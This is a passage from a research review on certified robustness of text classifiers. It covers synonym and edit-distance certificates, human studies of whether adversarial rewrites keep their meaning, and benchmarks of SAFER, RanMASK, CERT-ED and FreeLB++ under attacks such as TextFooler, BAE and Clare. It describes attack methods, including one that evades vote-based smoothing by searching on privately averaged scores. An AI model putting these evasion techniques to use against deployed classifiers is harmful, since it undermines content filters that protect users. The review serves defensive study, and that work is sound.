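| SpamAssassin, 90% | 6 | 10^37.49 | 6 | 10^38.66 |
| LUN, 90% | 6 | 10^34.51 | 6 | 10^37.94 |
| SatNews, 95% | 7 | 10^47.09 | 8 | 10^54.76 |

CERT-ED has the larger count on every dataset. On LUN, the two methods have the same overall median radius, but CERT-ED's count is about 2,700 times larger because RanMASK's typical radius drops to 5 on the longer half of the texts.

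On AG News, by contrast, covering insertions and deletions as well as substitutions multiplies the number of covered texts by only about 2.5. This number depends mainly on how many new words the attacker may introduce, and two edits can introduce at most two, whether by substitution or insertion. Insertions mainly add longer versions of the text, and deletions add very few texts.

Allowing a third substitution has a far greater effect, multiplying the count for a 38-word text by about 600,000. A certificate for three substitutions would therefore look vastly larger than CERT-ED's certificate for two edits of any kind, even though it would not cover inserting a single word. Certified cardinality barely reflects the additional kinds of edit that motivated CERT-ED.

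The number of covered texts also depends on an arbitrary choice of vocabulary size. The figure of 50,265 is the number of tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary, and Huang and colleagues note that this choice is part of the threat model. A vocabulary ten times larger would multiply the count by 100 at radius 2 and by a million at radius 6, even if the classifier and the proof stayed the same. RanMASK also covers invented strings, so its true count is infinite unless word length is limited.

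The count also doesn't measure how accurate the classifier is. With 95% of the words masked, RanMASK was no better than guessing on IMDB, probably because it gave nearly every review the same label, yet its median radius was 2 and its median count was 10^9.40. If wrong predictions count as zero and half the reviews are misclassified, the median lies midway between zero and the smallest score among the other half. A four-word review in which every word may change has a radius of 4 and a count of 10^18.8, and halving the radius and the exponent gives the reported figures. Huang and colleagues also plot certified accuracy against the count, which avoids this problem. On SatNews, CERT-ED's certificates are up to 10^10 times larger than RanMASK's at the same certified accuracy.

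### Ten to the thirty-first synonyms

The synonym sets of Jia and colleagues contain a median of 10^31 texts per IMDB review. CERT-ED's median on the same dataset, at a deletion rate of 90%, is 10^14.49, smaller by a factor of more than 10^16.

But the two sets have almost nothing in common. Suppose a review has 32 replaceable words with eight synonyms each, which gives 9^32, or about 3 × 10^30 texts. Those with at most two replaced words number

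1 + 32 × 8 + 496 × 64 = 32,001.

Only these 32,001 texts also lie within two substitutions of the original. They are a tiny fraction of either set, so the ratio between the two counts compares the sizes of two large sets that have almost no texts in common.

Which set matters more depends on the attacker. The first covers an attacker who rewrites a whole review with mild synonyms, and the second covers one who inserts a single strong word.

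Reordering words gives an even larger set. A text of 38 different words has 38! ≈ 5 × 10^44 orderings, and a classifier that ignores order gives all of them the same label, so no proof is needed. That set exceeds the median synonym set by 13 orders of magnitude, yet the same classifier may fail when one word changes. In Text-CRS's tests, BERT's certified accuracy against reordering of the entire text was 94.4% on AG News and 91.8% on IMDB, about the same as the accuracy of the undefended models. A huge certified set can therefore be easy to obtain if the task doesn't depend on what the attacker is allowed to change.

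A synonym certificate and an edit certificate can be compared more directly on the texts they both cover than by their two totals. Both cover the 32,001 texts in the example, so if one method certifies a review, that method needs no further testing on it. For the remaining reviews, an ordinary network can classify all 32,001 versions, which shows exactly whether its prediction ever changes. A smoothed classifier that takes 1,000 random copies per prediction would need 32 million passes for each review, so the comparison would have to use shorter texts or a single replacement.

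## Do the texts in a perturbation set keep their meaning?

Requiring the original label on every text in a perturbation set is fair only if a careful reader would also give them all that label. Let h(x′) be the label that such a reader gives to x′. Most certificates then rest on the premise that

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in S(x).

Verification cannot test whether the texts in a perturbation set keep their meaning. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* pointed out that an altered text fails as an attack if the correct answer changes along with the classifier's, and that few attacks took this into account.

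### Two ways to get the set wrong

A perturbation set may include texts that deserve a different label from the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an attack changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. Many readers would also label the new text negative, but the evaluation counts BERT's answer as an error.

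Suppose that, for 10% of the test inputs, the perturbation set contains at least one text whose correct label differs from the original input's. A classifier that labels every text correctly then has a robust accuracy of only 90%. A classifier can exceed 90% certified accuracy only by giving some of these texts the original input's label, which is wrong for them. One with a certified accuracy of 94% must do this for at least 4% of the test inputs.

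A perturbation set may also leave out texts that mean the same as the original. Its certificates are still valid, but robust accuracy on the set can be much higher than on the rewordings people actually write. Le, Lee and colleagues collected over 600,000 character-level changes that people had made in real texts for *Perturbations in the Wild*. Synonym lists leave out changes of this kind.

A single list can both include words that change a text's meaning and omit words that keep it. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, use the review "I highly recommend it" as an example. Replacing "recommend" with "commend" would keep the meaning, but replacing it with "urge", which WordNet lists under another sense of "recommend", would not. If a list contains "urge" but not "commend", robust accuracy on the texts it generates could be higher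 or lower than on rewordings that keep the meaning.

### Robust training and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether training a classifier against synonym replacement makes it ignore real differences in meaning. They used MNLI, a dataset of premises and hypotheses like SNLI but with more varied texts. Their synonym attack may replace any number of words and succeeds if the classifier's answer changes. Their antonym attack replaces one word and succeeds if the answer stays the same. For example, after "employee" replaced "employers" in a hypothesis, BERT remained 99.5% confident that a premise about employers entailed it.

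The table gives the success rates of both attacks in per cent. A2T is a form of ordinary adversarial training.

| Training | BERT: synonyms | BERT: antonyms | RoBERTa: synonyms | RoBERTa: antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6 | 57.5 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

SAFER's training cut the synonym attack's success rate by about 70%, but it raised the antonym attack's success rate by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Smaller training batches strengthened both effects. In the extreme case, a classifier that treated "good" and "bad" as one word, as in the merged class described earlier, would make the same prediction whichever word appeared.

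Chen, Ji and Evans suggest that standard adversarial training has the same side effect, but A2T left the antonym results almost unchanged. Their own method moves the model's internal representations of synonym versions closer to that of the original text and those of antonym versions further away. It lowered the antonym attack's success rate by about 23 points but lost much of SAFER's protection against synonym attacks.

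An antonym doesn't always change the correct answer, so the antonym figures would be above zero even for a perfect classifier. The synonym lists may also have contributed to these figures. Chen, Ji and Evans follow SAFER's construction but describe the word vectors only as GloVe. If they skipped counter-fitting, the lists may have contained antonyms, and training would have taught the classifier to ignore those substitutions.

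### What readers made of attacked texts

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which replaces the words that most affect the classifier's output with near neighbours until the predicted label changes. They took 100 altered sentences from MR, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, and 100 from SNLI. Two native English speakers labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences. The two versions received the same label in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. The judges also rated each altered sentence as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to its original. The ratings averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

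Morris and colleagues examined whether TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues preserve meaning. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten crowd workers rated each of 100 successful examples from 1 to 5 on how well the changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues consider necessary. The workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer. A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts.

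Morris and colleagues then used further ratings to find limits that readers would accept. They chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between a word and its replacement, and 0.98 between the original and altered passages. With these limits and a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate against the same BERT models fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Across five datasets, the drop was between 71 and 88 percentage points. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Without it, the attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of the inputs. Removing the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two points.

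Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a much more negative conclusion in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They collected 100 word replacements from each of four attacks on BERT. Five workers saw each replacement in a short passage and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it preserved the meaning. A replacement counted as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree"). 24% of TextFooler's replacements were valid, as were 13% of those from PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet. For BERT-Attack and BAE, which use BERT to generate replacements, the figures were 7% and 3%.

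Most attacks replace several words. Hauser and colleagues call an altered text valid only if every replacement in it is valid, and they estimate the share of valid texts as

Σ p(i) × vⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of attacked texts with i replacements and v is the share of valid replacements. The result is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so they conclude that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

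In the largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 participants about more than 3,000 reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants labelled 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones correctly, so the attacks account for only about 17 points of the 28.1% error rate on altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues count that whole 28.1% as texts that changed class for the reader. Accuracy varied widely by attack. It was 55.4% for both BAE and CLARE, which is close to guessing. For four attacks, including TextFooler, it was above 84% and did not differ significantly from accuracy on the originals.

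### Why the findings differ

All four studies covered TextFooler, so its results are the easiest to compare.

| Study | What the judges rated | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Sentences, one at a time | Which label? | 92% agreement on MR |
| Jin and colleagues | Both versions | Similar? (0 to 1) | 0.91 on MR |
| Morris and colleagues | Both versions | Meaning preserved? (1 to 5) | 3.28 |
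| Hauser and colleagues | One replacement in a short passage | Meaning preserved? (1 to 7) | 3.47 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews, one at a time | Which label? | 85.9% correct |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Both versions | Meaning preserved? (1 to 4) | 2.47 |

Figures were high for both questions about labels but middling for all three about preserved meaning. Even within the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants usually recognised the sentiment of reviews altered by TextFooler but rated them only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning. A review can lose much of its detail and still express the same sentiment, which is all that a certificate for a sentiment classifier depends on.

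One synonym list can't suit every task, because a substitution that preserves the correct label in one task can change it in another. Jin and colleagues note that changing "kid" to "girl" can turn an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one, although it would hardly affect the sentiment of a review. The label can change even when the meaning stays the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes modern from early modern English, for which replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

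The wording of the question also affects the ratings. On MR, Morris and colleagues' workers rated TextFooler's texts 3.37 on average, or 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues report. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two texts "similar" if the texts share most of their words, even when the meaning differs. The two studies may also have rated different texts. Jin and colleagues attacked an LSTM and give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues attacked BERT and give it as 0.5.

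Hauser and colleagues' figure is so extreme mainly because they multiply validity rates based on judgements of single words. If 24% of replacements are valid, their formula gives a text a 24% probability of being valid after one replacement, 5.8% after two, and 1.4% after three. Nearly every text with many replacements therefore fails, regardless of how a reader would judge the whole text.

The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate of the share of valid texts too high, because readers become less tolerant as changes add up. But valid replacements may cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimate too low. For example, if every text had three replacements, all valid in a quarter of the texts and all invalid in the rest, 25% of the texts would be valid, but the formula would give 1.6%. Their figure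 is therefore not a reliable measure of how often the correct label changed, which Dyrmishi and colleagues measured directly.

### Neighbours that are not synonyms

Chiang and Lee used WordNet to check the substitutes. In 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered, only 20% of the 26,600 replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the sentence. Another 75% were synonyms of the word in a different sense.

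They also looked at counter-fitted word vectors, the source of many certified lists. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of an attacked word, they found these averages:

| Relation to the original word | Number of neighbours |
|---|---|
| Synonym, same sense | 0.22 |
| Synonym, different sense | 1.01 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

Counter-fitting evidently keeps antonyms out, but it does not produce lists of synonyms. The standard is strict, however, because WordNet separates fine shades of meaning. Software also decided which sense each sentence used, and replacing a word with a non-synonym may not change the topic of a news item. Jia and colleagues' certified lists also stop at eight neighbours, which are probably better than the next 22.

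The usual filters catch few of the bad substitutes. Chiang and Lee tested how well word similarity separates synonyms of the right sense from those of the wrong sense. It scored only 0.627, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sentence encoders did no better. After up to ten words were replaced with random common words, the similarity to the original passage was still roughly 0.80 or higher, and attacks often accept anything above 0.85 or a lower limit. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did.

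Grammar checkers also miss many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per news item into the wrong form, the checker that Morris and colleagues had used found only 0.97 errors. The texts from Morris and colleagues' stricter attack therefore contain more grammatical errors than the reported rate of zero suggests. An attacker can also target such filters, as *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes. *Q-FAKER* (2025) still judges its altered texts by sentence similarity, fluency as measured by a language model, and the number of grammatical errors.

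### Newer judges

Some later studies report better results from human readers. In *PromptRobust* (2023), five evaluators compared 100 altered language-model prompts with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable for each kind of attack. In *DA^3* (2023), three judges rated 50 pairs per dataset, and the paper's attack scored higher than TextFooler for preserving meaning. The judges used Jin and colleagues' scale, so the concern about asking for "similarity" applies here too.

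*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes using language models to choose the synonyms. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), GPT-5 scored whether stylistic edits kept the meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1, and gave several kinds of edit 1.000. Such a judge is probably more sensitive to word sense than a cosine limit, but its agreement with human readers needs to be tested for each task.

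Neither people nor models can check all 10^31 versions of a film review. They can check each substitute in its original context, as the language-model filter of Jia and colleagues does, but substitutes that are acceptable individually may change the label when combined. Substitutes that each change the label may also preserve it when combined. For example, changing "hardly dull" to "rather dull" or "hardly lively" reverses a compliment, but making both changes gives "rather lively", which restores it.

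### From attacked texts to certified sets

The texts in these studies come from successful attacks rather than a random sample of the perturbation set. An attack keeps searching until the classifier changes its answer, and it can do this by finding a word that really does indicate another label. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler replaced in news items appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, while the words it inserted appeared a median of 18 times. Only 25% of the inserted words were most frequent in the correct class, compared with 67% of the words they replaced. Successful attacks therefore probably include a higher share of bad texts than the set as a whole.

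Still, the premise that all texts in a set share a correct label fails if even one text has a different label. Attacks are a good way to find such texts, but each attack searches only its own set. TextFooler considers 50 neighbours per word, so its results are weak evidence about a list of eight closer neighbours.

The most relevant evidence comes from Dyrmishi and colleagues, who tested nine attacks with human participants, including the version of the genetic attack that Jia and colleagues used. Participants labelled 84.2% of that attack's texts correctly, 4.6 percentage points less than for the original texts. Allowing for participants' ordinary errors, we would expect this difference if the attack had reversed the sentiment of about 6% of texts, or made about 12% so unclear that readers had to guess. The difference is not statistically significant, so the true share could be zero. The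 attack scored 2.67 out of 4 for preserving meaning, the highest of the nine.

The attack changes at most 20% of the words, while the certificates allow any number of replacements. For a 230-word review with 10^31 versions, a random version changes 29 to 52 words on average (13% to 22%), depending on how the substitutes are spread over the text, which is close to what the participants saw. But the set also contains versions with every replaceable word changed, and none of these studies tested those versions on readers. Researchers could test this directly by asking readers to label random and extreme versions of reviews that a classifier has certified. If readers reversed some labels, the certificate would prove that the classifier gets those versions wrong.

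The attack results of Morris and colleagues illustrate that a stricter set can make the same classifier look far more robust. TextFooler compares each altered text only with the version before the latest replacement, so the text can drift away from the original. Hauser and colleagues made a smaller correction by comparing it with the original instead, at about the same similarity limit. This cut the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

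Part of a gain in certified accuracy can likewise come from a new filter on the synonym list. That part is legitimate if the filter removed only texts with a different correct label, because the old figure was then too low, but misleading if it removed fair rewordings, and strict filters do remove some. Hauser and colleagues object that the limits of Morris and colleagues exclude many replacements that their workers had accepted. Certifying the old classifier on the new list would at least show how much of the gain comes from the filter.

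### Attackers who only need to be understood

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues object to requiring that altered texts look natural. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and still offend the reader, so the changes can be obvious. The researchers released Advbench, a collection of datasets for five security tasks, and a simple rule-based attack that they consider closer to what real attackers do.

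*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) argues that spammers and social media users would need access to the classifier or its training data to pick damaging synonyms, and that it is easier for them to insert underscores, write "Hilter" for "Hitler" or use words that sound alike. Morris and colleagues also accept that some attackers don't need to avoid suspicion, since people who download an illegally distributed document know that someone has altered it.

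Fluency matters when the attacker has to deceive the reader as well as the classifier. A phishing email or a fake review fails if it looks wrong. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected a computer of altering 60% of the attacked texts, compared with 21% of the originals.

For abuse and much spam, though, Chen, Gao and colleagues' argument supports using sets defined by edits rather than synonym lists. Edit sets include misspellings, inserted junk and broken grammar. They also include texts whose edits have removed the offer or insult, so they don't satisfy the premise about labels either. This matters less for a spam filter than for a sentiment classifier. Spammers gain nothing from a message without their offer, and wrongly blocking it does harm only if someone has a legitimate reason to send the same text.

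The limit on the number of edits is harder to justify. An attacker who doesn't care about fluency can add a paragraph of harmless text, but CERT-ED's median radius for spam was 10 words when it deleted 95% of the text.

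## Do certified models stay robust outside the set they were certified for?

A certificate doesn't apply if the attacker uses a word missing from the synonym list, inserts a word when the proof covers only replacements, or submits a text that nobody certified. A failure in these cases doesn't refute the proof. But people who train a classifier for certification usually hope it will also resist attacks the proof doesn't cover, and attack experiments can test whether it does.

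### Words outside the synonym list

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, attacked four kinds of network on SST-2, each with and without certifiable training. Three of the certifiable networks were trained with interval bounds on the synonym list of Jia and colleagues. The fourth, a small Transformer, was trained with tighter bounds against up to six word replacements from the same list. The genetic attack replaces words with counter-fitted synonyms, while BAE replaces them with words to which BERT assigns a high probability in the sentence. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

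| Network | Genetic: ordinary | Genetic: certifiable | BAE: ordinary | BAE: certifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 57.0 | 28.0 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| Convolutional | 62.0 | 23.0 | 71.0 | 64.4 |
| LSTM | 60.0 | 24.0 | 68.3 | 61.0 |
| Transformer | 73.0 | 56.0 | 74.3 | 71.6 |

Interval training cut the genetic attack's success rate by 29 to 39 percentage points but BAE's by only about seven. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BAE does better against these networks because it can use words outside the list.

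Some of BAE's successful attacks are not classifier errors. In one example, BAE replaced "bad" with "great" in a sentence comparing a film to "a bad high school production of grease", and the predicted label changed to positive. A good classifier might well change its prediction here, and the readers tested by Dyrmishi and colleagues were close to guessing on BAE's texts. Interval training cannot and should not reduce such flips, so the seven points probably understate how much it helps against fair substitutions outside the list.

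A cleaner test keeps the attack fixed and changes only the synonym list that the defender trains on. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports this test for SAFER on AG News. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 46.6% when it used the attacker's synonyms, which came from counter-fitted vectors, and 31.8% when it used a list built from plain GloVe vectors. An undefended BERT scored 19.1%, so SAFER kept a little under half of its gain when the lists differed. Two uncertified defences that also train on synonym lists lost 16 and 11 points in the same comparison.

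It is hard to judge how much the two lists differed. Li and colleagues report that about 70% of the words in the defender's list also appear in the attacker's, and that for those words the attacker's list contains 73% of the defender's synonyms. They do not report the share of the attacker's synonyms that the defender had trained on, which would be more relevant.

### Certified methods in a shared benchmark

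Published defences are hard to compare because each paper limits the attacker differently. Li and colleagues therefore tested eleven defences on BERT under the same limits. The attacker could choose from at most 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words on AG News or 10% on IMDB. The altered text had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. The attacker could query the model at most 50 times per word of the original text. Defenders could not see the attacker's synonym list.

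SAFER and RanMASK were the only certified methods tested. The benchmark paper lists interval methods but does not test them, presumably because every defence had to run on BERT. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, with each method's rank among the eleven defences in brackets. TextBugger is another attack that replaces the most influential words first.

| Data and attack | No defence | SAFER | RanMASK | FreeLB++ |
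|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 19.1 | 31.8 (5) | 37.9 (3) | 51.5 (1) |
| AG News, TextBugger | 23.5 | 41.2 (4) | 45.0 (2) | 55.9 (1) |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 27.2 | 39.3 (9) | 49.5 (1) | 41.8 (7) |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 10.3 | 39.5 (2) | 22.0 (7) | 45.3 (1) |
| IMDB, TextBugger | 5.3 | 40.0 (2) | 18.0 (7) | 42.9 (1) |
| IMDB, BERT-Attack | 5.8 | 38.5 (2) | 36.0 (3) | 39.9 (1) |

FreeLB++, which came first in five of the six comparisons, has no certificate. It is a form of adversarial training that shifts the word vectors in whatever direction most increases the error and trains on the result. The original FreeLB caps these shifts at a very small size. Li and colleagues removed the cap and allowed more steps, which also raised accuracy on unaltered AG News texts to 95.1%, compared with 91.7% for RanMASK. FreeLB++ is their own method, so the ranking is not entirely independent,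 but its margins over the certified methods on AG News under TextFooler and TextBugger are large.

The benchmark also lets the attacker change far more words than the certificates cover. The limit is 10% of the words in an IMDB review, or about 20 on average, and 30% of the words in an AG News item, or about 13. RanMASK's median certified radius on AG News is at most four words. The benchmark therefore measures how useful these methods are outside their guarantees.

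The versions of SAFER and RanMASK that Li and colleagues tested had no guarantees. The certificates apply to a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the text, but Li and colleagues averaged the network's scores over the copies because voting makes the usual attacks much weaker. With voting, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rises from 31.8% to 78.6%.

TextFooler searches for replacements that lower the correct label's score, even slightly, and keeps them while changing more words. When the random copies differ little from the original, the classifier gives nearly all of them the same label, so most single replacements leave the vote unchanged. TextFooler then finds no replacement that lowers the score, so it leaves the word unchanged.

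Voting can lead a model with weaker certificates to score higher under attack than one with stronger certificates. RanMASK cannot certify even one changed word when it masks only 5% of the words, but it can certify several when it masks 90%. With voting, the 5% version scored 68.6% under TextFooler and the 90% version scored 47.9%. With averaged scores, the 90% version did better, as expected, scoring 37.9% against 21.5% for the 5% version.

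An attacker who has the network could get around this obstacle by computing the averaged scores privately, using them to guide the search, and submitting only the final text to the voting classifier. The threat model for smoothing allows this, so accuracy measured under an attack that uses only votes could greatly overestimate robustness.

### Five attacks on CERT-ED and RanMASK

CERT-ED's certificate covers inserted and deleted words, and RanMASK's does not. Huang and colleagues tested whether the wider guarantee helps in practice by attacking both methods on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets, with RanMASK masking 90% of the words and CERT-ED deleting 90%. Among the attacks, Clare and BAE-I insert words, TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace them, and DeepWordBug changes characters. Each cell gives RanMASK's accuracy under attack, then CERT-ED's, in per cent.

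| Data | Clare | BAE-I | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 77.3 / 67.9 | 79.6 / 78.1 | 45.1 / 54.4 | 48.5 / 56.1 | 47.7 / 56.9 |
| IMDB | 85.5 / 82.3 | 81.9 / 71.1 | 52.4 / 55.3 | 53.0 / 54.0 | 45.9 / 49.9 |
| SpamAssassin | 95.4 / 95.2 | 96.0 / 94.9 | 93.5 / 94.7 | 93.9 / 95.5 | 92.1 / 94.3 |
| LUN | 93.8 / 95.3 | 96.4 / 96.6 | 88.8 / 92.4 | 90.5 / 93.9 | 90.5 / 93.3 |
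| SatNews | 91.2 / 93.2 | 91.2 / 91.7 | 74.5 / 83.3 | 80.7 / 83.5 | 80.8 / 81.8 |

CERT-ED does better in all 15 comparisons under attacks that replace words or change characters, which both certificates cover. It does worse against Clare and BAE-I on AG News and IMDB, and slightly worse on the spam data, even though only its certificate covers insertions.

RanMASK helps against insertions in practice. Under the Clare attack on AG News, it scores 77.3%, compared with 29.5% for an undefended RoBERTa. Hiding 90% of the words also hides most of the inserted ones, whether or not the proof covers insertions. This doesn't explain why CERT-ED, which has the wider certificate, does worse.

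### Time limits and query limits

Huang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it had not succeeded within ten minutes. CERT-ED classifies a text about three times as fast as RanMASK, so an attack on CERT-ED can try up to three times as many altered texts in that time. On AG News, the Clare attack submitted an average of 8,891 texts to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. The time limit therefore makes a slow classifier look more robust than a fast one, although a real attacker could wait longer.

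On SatNews, every Clare attack on either method timed out, so the 91.2% and 93.2% in the table are accuracies on unaltered text and do not measure robustness.

A later experiment in the AdaptDel paper shows how much the limits can matter. Huang and colleagues gave each attack two hours but capped all of them at 3,000 queries. In the first experiment, only Clare had a query cap, and it was 10,000. These are the IMDB results for the two insertion attacks:

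| Attack and defence | 10 minutes | 2 hours, 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clare, RanMASK | 85.5 | 68.0 |
| Clare, CERT-ED | 82.3 | 67.5 |
| BAE-I, RanMASK | 81.9 | 68.0 |
| BAE-I, CERT-ED | 71.1 | 69.0 |

In the second experiment, RanMASK's lead of almost 11 points under BAE-I disappears. Its accuracy under Clare drops by more than 17 points despite the lower query cap, which suggests that the ten-minute limit had inflated its earlier accuracy. The experiment used only 200 texts per dataset, but the resulting standard error of about three points per figure is too small to explain that drop. It did not include AG News, so CERT-ED's nine-point deficit under Clare on that dataset remains unexplained, apart from the difference in queries.

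Limits on the attack can change which defence seems better. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, ordinary FreeLB beat RanMASK on IMDB under TextFooler by 29.4% to 22.0%. In the AdaptDel experiment, which lists no cap on the share of changed words, RanMASK won by 43.0% to 10.0%. The two tests also used different base networks, and the benchmark's averaged scores put RanMASK at a disadvantage, so these results don't show that the word cap alone caused the reversal.

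FreeLB also shows that a model robust to one kind of edit may not be robust to another. In the AdaptDel experiment, it had the highest accuracy on IMDB under both insertion attacks, at 73.0% and 73.5%, but only 6.0% under BERT-Attack. The three smoothed classifiers stayed between 43% and 69% under all five attacks.

### Edits beyond the radius

CERT-ED's certificate covers insertions only up to the certified radius, which is typically three words on AG News and two on IMDB at a deletion rate of 90%. The attacks are not limited to that radius, so they can succeed without contradicting a certificate. On the spam data, where the median radius is six, no attack lowered CERT-ED's accuracy by more than about three points.

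Sampling can also let an attack succeed inside the certified radius. Huang and colleagues used 4,000 copies of a text to compute its certificate, but only 100 for each prediction during the attacks, to save time. Suppose there are two labels and 55% of all possible copies get the correct one. A majority vote over 100 copies then gives the wrong label about 13% of the time. If the classifier draws new copies for each query, an attack that submits thousands of texts will sometimes succeed by chance.

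A larger certified radius does not necessarily bring higher accuracy under attack. On IMDB, AdaptDel has a mean certified radius of 2.86, against 2.35 for CERT-ED, but its accuracy under the five attacks was between zero and 4.5 points lower, a difference within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues explain that AdaptDel chooses its deletion rates for the worst case assumed in the proof, and that actual attacks follow search rules that may not produce anything like that case.

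Accuracy depends more on what the attacker can observe. Huang and colleagues also tested CERT-ED on texts that had fooled the undefended network. On AG News, CERT-ED labelled 89.7% of TextFooler's texts correctly, compared with 94.2% of their originals. When TextFooler could query CERT-ED directly, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 56.1%.

### Attacks that use language models

BAE-I, BERT-Attack and Clare already use language models, but only to generate candidate words for a particular position. A fixed search procedure then selects which candidates to keep. A current language model could instead rewrite the whole text and revise it repeatedly based on the classifier's output.

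The 2025 evaluations of AdaptDel and *CluCERT* do not include an attacker of this kind. *CluCERT* is more relevant because its classifier is a language model, in this test the chatbot Vicuna. *CluCERT* uses two attacks from 2018, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. On AG News, they succeeded in 29.8% and 26.9% of cases respectively, compared with 47.1% and 42.6% when RanMASK protected the same model. On SST-2, they succeeded against *CluCERT* in 41.3% and 31.2% of cases. The results include no figures for undefended Vicuna, so they cannot show how much of its resistance comes from smoothing.

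Even a stronger attack cannot change a model's prediction inside a valid certified set. But rewriting one sentence usually changes more than the two or three words that CERT-ED typically certifies on reviews and news items. Accuracy under older attacks is weak evidence of how well these classifiers would resist such rewrites.

### Sentences near the test set

Even if the attacker uses only substitutions from the synonym list, a certificate applies only to the text it was computed for. Zhang and colleagues asked whether networks that resist synonym replacement on test sentences also resist it on similar sentences. They call a network second-order robust if a single synonym replacement never changes the label it assigns to any sentence near a test sentence.

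The search starts with a test sentence and looks at listed synonym pairs with one word in that sentence. It picks the pair whose two words, scored alone, get the most different scores from the network. It then changes other words in the sentence, using a language model to suggest up to 20 likely words for each position. The new sentence has to read naturally but can differ in meaning from the original, because the search only tests whether the network gives the same answer before and after the synonym replacement.

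For each candidate sentence, the network computes the probability of a positive label with each of the two synonyms. If p_low is the smaller probability and p_high the larger, the search minimises

−log(1 − p_low) − log(p_high),

which pushes the two answers apart. After each round of changes it keeps the 20 best sentences. It stops once the two synonyms give different labels, or after six rounds.

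For example, one of the interval-trained networks labelled "a tender, heartfelt family drama" positive, and the label stayed the same when "deepest" replaced "heartfelt". The search changed the sentence to "a somber, heartfelt funeral drama". The network labelled this positive too, but replacing "heartfelt" with "deepest" changed the label to negative.

The table shows how often the search succeeded against the certifiably trained networks on 872 sentences from SST-2. The exhaustive search tries every suggested combination of up to two changes. The random search changes up to six words without guidance.

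| Network | Exhaustive, up to 2 words (%) | Guided, up to 6 words (%) | Random, up to 6 words (%) | Words changed in guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 81.5 | 88.4 | 18.8 | 1.4 |
| Convolutional | 91.0 | 96.0 | 22.3 | 1.3 |
| LSTM | 62.9 | 77.5 | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 96.2 | 25.1 | 1.3 |

For the convolutional network and the Transformer, about 96% of test sentences have such a neighbour, on average only 1.3 words away. Without certifiable training, the guided search found one for at least 98% of the sentences for every network. Certifiable training therefore barely reduced these failures, except in the LSTM and, to a lesser extent, the bag-of-words network.

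For a 20-word sentence with 20 suggestions per position, the search can choose from up to 400 neighbours with one changed word and 76,000 with two. A single failure among them counts against the network.

These results do not invalidate any certificate. An attempt to certify the network's answer for "a somber, heartfelt funeral drama" would fail, because a listed replacement changes the label. But certified accuracy on test sentences does not guarantee that the network is stable on all similar sentences.

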